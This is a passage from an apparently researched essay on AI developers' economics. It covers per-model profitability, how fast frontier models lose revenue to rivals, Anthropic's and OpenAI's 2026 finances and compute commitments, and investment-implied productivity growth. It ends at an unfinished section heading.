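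The company also has to pay for running its models out of that income. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after running costs. A model whose revenue is twice its development cost only breaks even at a gross margin of 50%, and recovers 60% of its development cost at a margin of 30%.

### GPT-5's four months

Amodei's claim is hard to check because developers don't publish accounts for single models. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) uses press reports to estimate the accounts for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from 7 August to 11 December 2025. It counts everything OpenAI sold in that period, including access to older models such as GPT-4o.

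Revenue was about $6 billion and the computing to serve users cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of around $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30%. Staff, marketing and administration used up almost all of it, even without counting research. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. GPT-5's gross profit covered about 40% of that, and at the same monthly rate it would have needed another six months to cover the rest.

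Sevilla and colleagues admit there is no clean way to attribute research to a single model. They left out earlier work that GPT-5 built on, but included experiments that may help its successors. How research is attributed matters less for a company that replaces its flagship every four months. If it spends $5 billion on research between launches, each flagship has to earn about $5 billion to cover it, whichever model the research was for.

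The cost of serving free users matters more. They accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. Excluding that cost, GPT-5's gross profit would have been $3.6 billion to $4 billion, still less than the research cost. But excluding all of it would overstate the profit, because giving ChatGPT away is OpenAI's main way of advertising it.

GPT-5 therefore looks like a counterexample to Amodei's claim, but it is only one model from one company. Margins have since improved elsewhere. The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's gross margin is above 80%, before subtracting training costs and the revenue it shares with distributors such as Amazon. At an 80% margin, GPT-5's revenue would have left $4.8 billion, almost enough to pay for the research.

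Anthropic has also shown that a developer can report a profit while still scaling. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, after paying to train new models, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). In Amodei's scheme, this happens when income from the current models grows faster than spending on the next ones.

### What a six-month-old model still earns

Azhar highlighted a finding in Anthropic's prospectus that over 80% of revenue comes from models six months old or less, which shows how quickly a developer must replace its products. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) compares AI developers to film studios, which are only as good as their next film, and concludes that a frontier model has "a six-month half-life".

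The figure implies a shorter half-life than that. If Anthropic launched equally valuable models at a steady pace and each lost half its income every six months, models older than six months would bring in half of the revenue. They actually bring in less than a fifth, which under the same assumptions about launches means a half-life of at most eleven weeks. Anthropic's rapid growth explains part of the difference, since newer models sell into a larger market.

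Where the old models' customers went matters more. If they all moved to a new Claude model on the day it came out, the old model's income would fall to zero and Anthropic would lose nothing. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, reads the figure as a sign of "a rapid race against churn", meaning the loss of customers. But Armstrong notes that Anthropic's larger customers from a year earlier now pay it about nine times as much, so most of the turnover must have been customers upgrading to newer models. Anthropic still has to pay for the new models that keep those customers.

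### How rivals wear a model out

Zhang and colleagues found that on OpenRouter, where buyers can easily switch models, the median frontier model lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks, counting from its fourth week on sale, and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how the researchers modelled buyers' loyalty to a developer.

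A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, don't wear out, so a model answers a question as well after a year as on its first day. It loses customers because rivals improve. An advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share by about fifteen, and the frontier advances by about that much each year. A model that stands still should therefore keep only about a fifteenth of its share after a year. In symbols, with t in years,

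share after t years = starting share × 15^(−t).

That gives a half-life of about 13 weeks, close to the 12 that the researchers observed. They found a similar match across twelve kinds of use, although the formula failed badly for translation, where models did not lose share at all. A frontier model's half-life was 29 weeks in role-play but only nine in programming, where customers care most about capability. A developer that sells mainly to programmers, as Anthropic does, has the least time to recover its costs.

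Kedrosky expects falling token prices to be the problem for Anthropic, because about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to how much they use. On OpenRouter, however, models rarely changed price after launch, and price cuts explained almost none of the lost market share. Model developers lost customers to new models that offered more for the same money.

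When the market is growing, a model's income can fall much less than its market share. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year had lost about nine-tenths of its share but earned only 8% less. But OpenRouter grew faster than the leading developers did. If it had grown only as fast as their revenue, the same model's income would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

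Rivals release models too often for a developer to count on a break between them. Zhang and colleagues followed leading models and found that, while each was on sale, other companies released 48 to 74 comparable or better models, more than one every two weeks. Sevilla and colleagues say Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook the basic version of GPT-5 within three months. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, when Mowshowitz thinks its models fell behind. He also mentions claims that use falls in the summer, so competition may explain only part of the slowdown.

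### Open models and copies

Open-weight models, the best of which are some months behind the frontier, limit how long a developer can keep earning from an old model, even if its main rivals stop improving theirs. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a leading developer that stopped releasing models while the others kept releasing them would lose about 87% of its share in a year. If all the closed developers stopped together, each would still lose about 41%, because alternatives they don't control would keep improving.

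The second estimate is rough because the model treats those alternatives as open-weight, while in the data they also include free services and many small models. Still, it gives some support to the concern that a developer can't stop improving its models and keep collecting its profits. It also suggests that the leading developers lose profits mainly to one another.

Copying speeds up the replacement, and it gets cheaper as methods improve. According to Armstrong, 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who broke its rules, mostly AI developers using Claude's answers to train their own models. On third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, that would be around $1 billion. Anthropic cut these customers off in August and September, giving up immediate income to slow down its competitors.

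### What survives the model

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that, with these losses, a frontier model's lifetime revenue is worth only 0.53 to 0.65 times its annualized revenue a month after launch. This assumes that the market grows about as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and it discounts later revenue at 10% a year. The $3 billion model that starts out earning $2 billion a year after running costs would therefore bring in only $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion and never break even, instead of breaking even after 18 months.

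To repay $3 billion with a gross margin of 60%, the model would need sales at an annual rate of roughly $8 billion to $9 billion within a month of launch. Keeping an old model available adds little revenue. Developers typically announce a model's withdrawal after eleven months, and by then it has already earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter.

Developers can still have good reason to build such models, because part of the $3 billion buys data, methods and partly trained models that they can use in the next generation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that what carries over loses roughly 40% to 50% of its value a year as rivals close a developer's lead, compared with 96% for a single model. If only $1 billion of the $3 billion went on work that later models couldn't use, the model would earn back that $1 billion, and its successors would have to earn back the other $2 billion.

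No developer publishes this split, so outsiders can't tell how much of its research spending is still worth something a year later. Whichever way the researchers divided the spending, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 revenue after inference costs was less than the value their models and methods lost that year. The exception was OpenAI when the researchers left out the cost of its free users.

Counting profit model by model therefore understates the first model's profit if it charges that model for everything its successors will also use, and overstates a model's profit if it assumes earnings will continue at their launch rate. The first objection can be raised against GPT-5's accounts and the second against Amodei's example, at least for customers who can switch as easily as those on OpenRouter. Large companies that have tested one model thoroughly and built their software around it probably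 switch more slowly.

### Who gets the value the developer loses

When customers leave a model for a better one, the rival gains their business and they get a model they prefer, so the first developer's loss isn't an equal loss to society. Armstrong reports Anthropic's claim that each of its releases cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. At those rates, customers save money on the tasks they were already buying, and they must buy 33% to 82% more tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue the same.

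A developer that maximises its own profit ignores two effects on others. Some of its extra profit is taken from rivals and adds nothing to the total, so it has a reason to invest too much. Customers also get some benefit that it can't charge them for, which leaves it with too little reason to invest. Private investment exceeds what society would choose if the profit taken from rivals is larger than the benefit the developer can't charge for. In the two-firm example, customers gained nothing and all the extra profit came from the rival, so any spending was too much.

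Zhang and colleagues estimated the balance for AI. Let s be the developer's share of the market and s₀ the share of the alternatives outside the main closed developers. If developers set the prices that maximise their profits, then

profit taken from rivals / benefit not charged for = (1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s).

In early 2026, a typical leading developer had 27% of the market and the outside alternatives had 19%, which gives a ratio of 0.54/0.73, or 0.74. Because the ratio is below 1, developers invest less than would be best for society.

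The formula assumes that a better model attracts customers from every alternative in proportion to that alternative's share. About 74% of the new business then comes from rival developers. The other 26% comes from the outside alternatives, which the paper treats as selling at cost, so nobody loses profit on that business. At profit-maximising prices, the benefit customers don't pay for is as large as the developer's profit on all its new business, which is always more than the profit on the part taken from rivals.

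With these estimates, suppose an improvement would raise a developer's profit by $150 million.

| Effect of the improvement | $ million |
| --- | --- |
| Extra profit from existing customers | +50 |
| Profit from new business | +100 |
| Profit lost by rivals | −74 |
| Benefit that customers don't pay for | +100 |
| Total for society | +176 |

If the improvement cost $160 million, society would gain from it but the developer would turn it down. $176 million is only 17% more than $150 million, so the case for more investment is not strong even on these assumptions.

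High margins could reverse this result. Without the assumption about prices, the ratio is λ × m × (1 − s₀ − s), where m is the gross margin and λ measures how strongly buyers react to price. At a margin of 80%, developers invest too much if λ is above about 2.3. Buyers who react that strongly to price see the models as close substitutes, so they gain little from each improvement. A high margin also means that a developer loses a lot of profit on every customer a rival takes.

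Zhang and colleagues' estimates of λ range from 0.7 to about 2, all below the threshold, but the lowest ones probably understate how much buyers care about price. Anthropic's margin of over 80% makes the result less certain, though deducting the revenue it shares with distributors would lower that margin.

The result also depends on customers knowing what they gain. If they switch to a model because it tops a ranking, but it does their work no better, its developer takes the rival's profit and gives little in return. But the calculation also leaves out what rivals learn by copying and any gains to people who use the software OpenRouter's customers build, both of which would strengthen the case for more investment.

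The researchers also simulated how often competing developers would release models, and found that they would do so less often than is best for society. A cartel would release models even less often. The simulation suggests that an agreement among developers to slow down would raise their profits at their customers' expense. It could benefit society only if faster progress did harm that the researchers didn't count.

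### Harm to people outside the market

Zhang and colleagues count developers' profits and the gains of the businesses that buy from them, but not harm to anyone else. If a better model helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, the hospital pays for the damage even if it has never bought any AI. The developer has a financial reason to count that damage only if the law makes it pay or customers leave in protest.

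Fairly small harms would change the conclusion. In the $150 million example, society gains $26 million more than the developer. If the improvement did more than $26 million of damage to outsiders, the developer would have too much reason to invest. If the damage exceeded $176 million, society would be better off without the improvement, even if it cost nothing to develop. Nobody has a reliable estimate of such damage for a typical new model, so the figure of 0.74 isn't enough to determine whether the world spends too much on AI.

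The largest possible harm is human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how much of this risk faster growth could justify. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people use it. They can stop at any time and keep their gains.

Jones assumed that people in a rich country value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. One more year of AI brings a gain worth 10% of consumption, while its 1% risk is equivalent to a loss of 6% (1% × 6). The gain is larger, so they should go ahead. If the risk were 2% a year, the loss would be 12% and they should never start.

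By the same reasoning, people facing a risk of 1% a year should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How soon they reach the stopping point depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called γ (unrelated to the γ in Hao and Merrill's pricing model).

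| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |

If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, and people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and they should stop within five years. Economists regard both values as reasonable, so the answer depends heavily on a human preference that has little to do with AI. Jones also found that people should accept more risk if AI would cure diseases and lengthen their lives, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

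A developer that counted only its own profits would take much larger risks than Jones's society. Suppose another year of progress would make the company 10% more valuable but might, with probability p, destroy it along with everyone else. The company gains on average if

1.10 × (1 − p) > 1,

which is true for any p below about 9%. At today's incomes, the people in Jones's example would refuse any risk above 1.7%. The company accepts about five times as much because it counts only the loss of its own value, while they also count the loss of their lives.

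## Whether revenue is covering the spending

Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly all of its spending, including the training of new models. OpenAI's revenue covers less than half of its spending, and investors supply the rest. Both companies expect to spend far more over the next four years than they earn today.

Operating profit or loss is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including computing, research, staff and marketing. Net profit or loss also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts. For AI developers, the two have differed by tens of billions of dollars.

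### Anthropic's operating results

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The October prospectus covered the first half of 2026, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The table gives the results in billions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are calculated from the half-year totals.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating result |
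| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to March | 4.7 | 6.4 | −1.7 |
| April to June | 11.6 | 10.6 | +1.0 |
| July to September | 17.0 | 17.5 | −0.6 |
| Nine months | 33.2 | 34.5 | −1.3 |

Over the nine months, Anthropic spent $1.04 for every dollar it earned. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) points out that the second quarter was its only profitable one of the past seven. But Parekh calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

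In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its costs rose by $6.9 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's two reasons. It had rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It had also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

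Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The effect of renting computing is harder to judge. Anthropic needed the capacity, so it could have avoided only the extra price, which it hasn't published. If long-term contracts would have supplied the same computing for 30% less, Anthropic would have saved $1.5 billion, which would also have turned the loss into a profit.

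Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure, a third-quarter profit of $2.5 billion, which leaves out the donation charge and the shares it gives to staff. This overstates its profit, since a company that stopped paying its staff in shares would have to pay them more in cash. The trend is still informative. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the adjusted margin fell from 19% of revenue to 15%, largely because of the expensive short-term computing.

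Anthropic also had to charge less for new models and give large customers discounts, which took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Otherwise, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%.

Mowshowitz notes that by the end of June 2026, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. In the first half of that year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, even though it reported an operating loss. This can happen because some costs, such as paying employees in shares, use no cash. The $3.9 billion also doesn't account for equipment purchases.

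### Why the net losses were so large

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and another $23.3 billion for the third quarter. These losses are about 80 times its operating loss, and almost all come from the way accountants treat convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose a company borrows $100 and agrees to repay the lender with ten shares, which are worth $10 each at the time. If the share price then rises to $50, the company owes shares worth $500. Its accounts record a loss of $400, although it has paid nothing and its business has presumably been doing well. The loss is real for the other shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of the company than if it had agreed to repay the loan in cash. But it doesn't show whether customers are paying enough to cover the cost of AI.

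EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that changes in the value of such notes and similar contracts came to $21.9 billion in the third quarter, or 94% of the $23.3 billion net loss. Computing explains almost none of the net loss, because the operating loss was only about 2% of it. MarketWatch's headline refers to "the computing bill that erased its profit", which describes the operating result fairly well, although the donation charge also contributed.

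The first-half loss is easier to misread. About $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing notes, and Parekh found another $8.8 billion under "other expense" from revaluing agreements to buy notes. Together, the two charges slightly exceed the entire net loss. The Information, a technology news site, subtracted only the first and arrived at a remaining loss of about $8.4 billion, which would be worse than the whole of 2025. Because that figure still includes the second charge, it doesn't show how the business was doing. Mowshowitz says the notes have in effect already become shares, in which case most of these charges should now stop.

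### OpenAI's losses and its two flat months

OpenAI is private, so most of its recent figures come from leaks. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion, its costs at $34 billion and its operating loss at $20.9 billion. The net loss was $60.4 billion, mostly for the same reason as Anthropic's. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI's computing and owns part of the company.

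OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than Anthropic has lost since its founding, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts Anthropic's revenue that quarter at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.35 for each dollar of revenue, compared with $2.60 in 2025.

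| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Third-quarter operating result | −$0.6 billion | −$13.5 billion |
| Latest run-rate revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |
| Cash and similar assets | $146.6 billion, including a credit line | about $130 billion |

People who use ChatGPT without paying benefit from some of the money OpenAI loses, so not all of it is lost to society. The loss is still a problem for OpenAI's investors, who have been counting on growth to raise revenue enough to cover spending.

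That growth has stalled, at least for now. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and about 20% below the company's plan, so the plan must have been around $62 billion. According to Huxiu, OpenAI expected in October to reach $70 billion or more by year-end.

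The reports attribute the flat revenue partly to GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in mid-November and which several early testers disliked. Huxiu reports that the model won 5.9% of spending by customers who access models through their own software, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. But GPT-6.2 can't explain why revenue was already flat in October. Competition probably played a part. In its own explanation, OpenAI stresses that the market is at an early stage, and it told Forlini that its run-rate revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

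OpenAI had two flat months even though its total revenue had grown by nearly 50% that quarter. This is weak evidence that demand for AI as a whole has stopped growing, since Anthropic's sales rose quickly in October and Google's newest model was gaining customers in late November. It is better evidence that one developer's income can suddenly stop growing while its costs continue.

OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it expected at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for about three years at that pace. Raising more money has become harder. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by early November, according to Huxiu.

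OpenAI's infrastructure plans are much larger than these sums, at $856 billion up to 2030, or about 17 years of revenue at the present rate. If its revenue stayed flat, OpenAI would have to cut these plans, which is easier than breaking a contract.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's first November amendment put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030. In the next amendment, eight days later, those figures rose to $900.9 billion and $451.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Either 2030 figure works out at about $105 billion a year from October 2026 to December 2030.

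Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, while its own run-rate figure is $81 billion. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* that the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. The resulting figure is centred on mid-October, two months later than the quarter's revenue, and growth of about 9% a month between those dates would account for the whole difference. Although $81 billion fairly describes October's annualized revenue, it is a poor forecast of the next year because usage can fall as well as rise. The prospectus says of revenue that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

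Revenue also has to cover costs other than computing, which took about 44 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter. If that falls to 40 cents, Anthropic needs revenue of about $175 billion a year, more than twice its October run-rate, to cover a computing bill of $105 billion.

About $71 billion of the payments is due in the year to September 2027, and the rest averages roughly $117 billion a year after that. This schedule gives revenue more time to grow, but the largest payments are due when forecasts are least reliable.

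### A year's delay

Suppose Anthropic expects revenue of $100 billion in the year to September 2027 and growth of 50% a year after that. Suppose also that it spends 40% of its revenue on costs other than computing, and that its only computing bills are its existing commitments. In the delayed case, revenue stays at $68 billion for a year and then follows the same path one year late. The table is in billions of dollars, and each balance is the running total of surpluses and shortfalls since October 2026.

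| Year to September | Computing bill | Revenue on time | Balance | Revenue a year late | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 70 | 100 | −10 | 68 | −29 |
| 2028 | 117 | 150 | −37 | 100 | −86 |
| 2029 | 117 | 225 | −19 | 150 | −113 |
| 2030 | 117 | 338 | +67 | 225 | −95 |

If revenue arrives on time, Anthropic needs at most $37 billion from its reserves. That maximum rises to $113 billion if revenue arrives a year late, even though customers eventually buy just as much.

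Anthropic could survive such a delay. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised about $81 billion, though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders. Even a two-year delay would cost about $190 billion by September 2030, less than the roughly $228 billion total of those two amounts.

The company would be in much more trouble if its revenue stopped growing, as OpenAI's has for two months. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, the shortfall would reach about $227 billion by September 2030 and use up nearly all of that money. The company would still have about $450 billion of commitments to pay for 2031 to 2045.

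These results are milder than Amodei's warning that a company could go bankrupt if its growth came a year late, because he assumed faster growth. A developer whose growth is a year late has two-thirds of the revenue it planned for if it expected revenue to grow 1.5-fold a year, but only a tenth if it expected tenfold growth. Amodei was describing a company that buys computing expecting to grow as fast as Anthropic recently has. He said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic instead plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay for its computing if demand is weak.

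If the contracts follow that rule, Anthropic must think there is roughly a 90% chance that its revenue and reserves will cover them. Outsiders can't check the forecast behind that estimate. The third-quarter accounts suggest that the company had bought too little capacity in advance, since it paid a premium for $5.0 billion of computing. Buying too much would have cost it even more if demand had fallen short.

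### How firm the commitments are

Anthropic may not have to pay the whole $900.9 billion. About $213.8 billion in the first November amendment is for arrangements that have termination rights or depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money to build a data centre. If all of this were due before 2031 and Anthropic paid none of it, its bill would drop to about $55 billion a year. That is the most favourable case possible, and it probably isn't close to the truth, because some of the money must be due later.

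Much of the rest is a firm commitment, since some contracts require payment even for unused computing. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed price.

Flexible contracts also carry a risk for the buyer. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements under which Anthropic rents AI computing capacity from SpaceX. At full delivery, they cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Either side can end them with 90 days' notice, which can be given from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. This protects Anthropic if its sales fall. But if SpaceX found a better customer, Anthropic could lose the capacity before the data centres meant to replace it were ready. It would then have to turn customers away or pay more for capacity elsewhere.

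### The favourable reading

The journalist Kai Williams writes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) that Anthropic had more cash at the end of June than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. He considers its first operating profit a real achievement, but says the company needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recover what it has promised to spend.

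Williams thinks the important question is why Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. If the company lacked a good new model or enough computing power to serve its customers, growth should return. If most programmers who want Claude already have it, growth could slow further and the commitments would become hard to meet.

The October figures came out after he wrote, and they support the more optimistic answer. Run-rate revenue rose by about 14% in a month. At that pace it would grow 48% in a quarter, about as fast as in the third quarter, so growth had not slowed again. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year had also risen from over 950 to over 11,900 in twelve months, which makes the company less dependent on a few buyers. However, one month is a short record, and OpenAI's growth looked just as healthy in September.

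According to MarketWatch, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it had to spend over $600 billion on computing before 2031 and its revenue failed to keep up. Anthropic's actual commitments are about a quarter below that threshold.

### The case that the demand is hollow

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, argues in *Dead Money* (Zitron, 2026) that demand for AI computing is much narrower than it looks. He claims that OpenAI and Anthropic account for 70% to 80% of AI revenue and computing demand, and that they received over $217 billion in nine months, most of it from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those four companies sell them computing or chips, so in his view the suppliers are largely being paid with their own money.

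Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $8 billion of revenue and points to strong demand, although no outside customer has paid anything. Ehsan, who is less hostile to the industry, makes a similar point about Amazon and Alphabet. Both sell computing to Anthropic and own large stakes in it, so it is hard to tell how much their cloud businesses would have grown without those investments.

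Zitron's argument fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI's costs are more than double its revenue, so investors have to fund a large part of its computing bill. Anthropic has raised more from investors than OpenAI loses in cash each year, but it has kept nearly all of that money. Customers' payments covered its operating cash costs in the first half of 2026. The danger for Anthropic's suppliers is a future one, because they are building data centres for commitments that its present revenue can't cover.

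He also claims that $200 billion to $300 billion of Nvidia's chips are sitting in warehouses or in data centres with no power. He cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that more than half of the AI servers sold between 2026 and 2028 might have nowhere to plug in. If so, he is right that chip sales are a bad measure of AI use. But customers could still want the chips that have no power. Anthropic was paying extra for computing in the same quarter, which is hard to explain if there was a general surplus. Idle chips do reduce the return on investment, because they lose value while they sit unused.

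Zitron quotes a Fidelity investment strategist who said in September that rental prices for some older Nvidia chips were "flat to down". Epoch AI found that rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026. These could both be true if prices rose early in the year and then levelled off. A sustained fall would support Zitron's case and also make computing cheaper for developers without long contracts.

### The cloud companies and the wider gap

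The companies that build the data centres are very profitable, but their profits overstate how well revenue covers spending, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years it is expected to last. If a company buys $30 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, its cash falls by $30 billion at once, while its profit falls by only $6 billion a year.

Free cash flow counts the full cost of an investment immediately, so Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 despite a profit of $26.2 billion. Its operations brought in about $43 billion of cash, and it spent about $52 billion on buildings and equipment. The chips have barely begun to generate revenue, so a quarter like that doesn't show that the investment is bad. But more of the risk now falls on the outside investors who fund the shortfall.

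Changes in the value of their stakes in AI developers can raise or lower cloud companies' profits without any change in what they earn from selling AI. Ehsan reports that Amazon's second-quarter profit included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly because its stake in Anthropic had become more valuable. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in a quarter when its cloud revenue more than doubled.

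Adding up every company's revenue also overstates what users pay. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $50 for computing, Anthropic and Google report $150 of revenue between them. Only the law firm's $100 came from someone using AI, and it has to cover both companies' costs and leave them a profit.

Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports that AI spending across the economy far exceeds the revenue it brings in. The construction boom averages 3.6% of national output a year, a larger share than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecoms reached in their own booms. In a $30 trillion economy, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined run-rate revenue of about $131 billion, which would have to grow more than eightfold to match one year of that spending. This comparison leaves out the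 advertising, search and software income that other companies earn from AI, and it compares spending on assets that last for years with a single year's sales.

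## What current investment implies about expected returns

Companies are spending more on AI than they earn from it, which makes sense only if they expect much larger returns later. Economists can use a company's spending to estimate the returns it must expect, assuming the spending isn't a mistake. Suppose a baker pays $10,000 for an oven that loses a quarter of its value each year, and she wants a 15% return. The oven has to bring in $4,000 a year to cover $2,500 in lost value and provide a $1,500 return. If she buys it, anyone who knows these figures can infer that she expects it to bring in at least $4,000 a year.

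Wachter and Wachter applied this reasoning to the five American companies that do most of the spending on AI infrastructure. The table gives their capital expenditure in billions of dollars.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
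| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

### The productivity jump behind the spending

Wachter and Wachter assume that each company keeps adding capital, such as chips and buildings, until it expects another dollar of capital to bring in only what it costs. As in the baker's case, they use a 25% yearly loss of value and a 15% required return, so each dollar of capital has to bring in 40 cents a year to break even.

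In their model, the AI sector's output is z^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where K is its capital and z its productivity. The extra output from one more dollar of capital is then (1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3), and the break-even rule sets this equal to the cost:

(1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3) = 0.40.

The right-hand side is fixed, so K has to rise in proportion to z. A company that wants twice as much capital must believe that productivity has doubled.

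The spending figures show how much more capital the companies want. If the $155 billion of 2022 only replaced equipment as it wore out, the companies had 155/0.25 = $620 billion of capital. Let x be the factor by which they want to enlarge it. From 2024 to 2027 they have to replace a year's wear on the old capital ($155 billion), buy the additional capital (620x − 620) and replace three years' wear on the larger total (465x). Their spending over the four years comes to $2,452 billion, so

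155 + (620x − 620) + 465x = 2,452,

which gives an x of about 2.7. The companies are therefore investing as if productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7-fold.

At that size, the five companies would have about $1,670 billion of capital. The additional $1,050 billion would have to bring in about $420 billion a year after staff and other running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together have run-rate revenue of about $131 billion before any costs, although the five companies also expect income from their own advertising and software, and from other cloud customers.

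### From 5 to 58 points of extra growth

In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario for 2030, the AI sector, which made up about 3% of the US economy before the boom, grows 2.7-fold. This adds 1.7 times 3%, or about 5%, to total output, far more than Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.7% over ten years. Wachter and Wachter's other scenarios include one or two more jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030. They call the highest scenario the singularity, a term for a point at which AI progress becomes extremely fast.

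| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | Total rise in AI productivity | Extra growth by 2030 | AI share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7-fold | 5 points | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2-fold | 20 points | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5-fold | 58 points | 39% |

Only the 5 points come from the investment data. The higher figures depend on a 50% chance of another jump in each of the two years, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. The average across the scenarios is about 26 points, more than half from the singularity. A reader who doubts the 50% but accepts the rest of the calculation could still expect only 5 points.

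Some executives expect much more than any of these scenarios. Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is more than 20 times what the AI sector would produce after the first jump, and reaching it would take roughly three more jumps.

### Changing the assumptions

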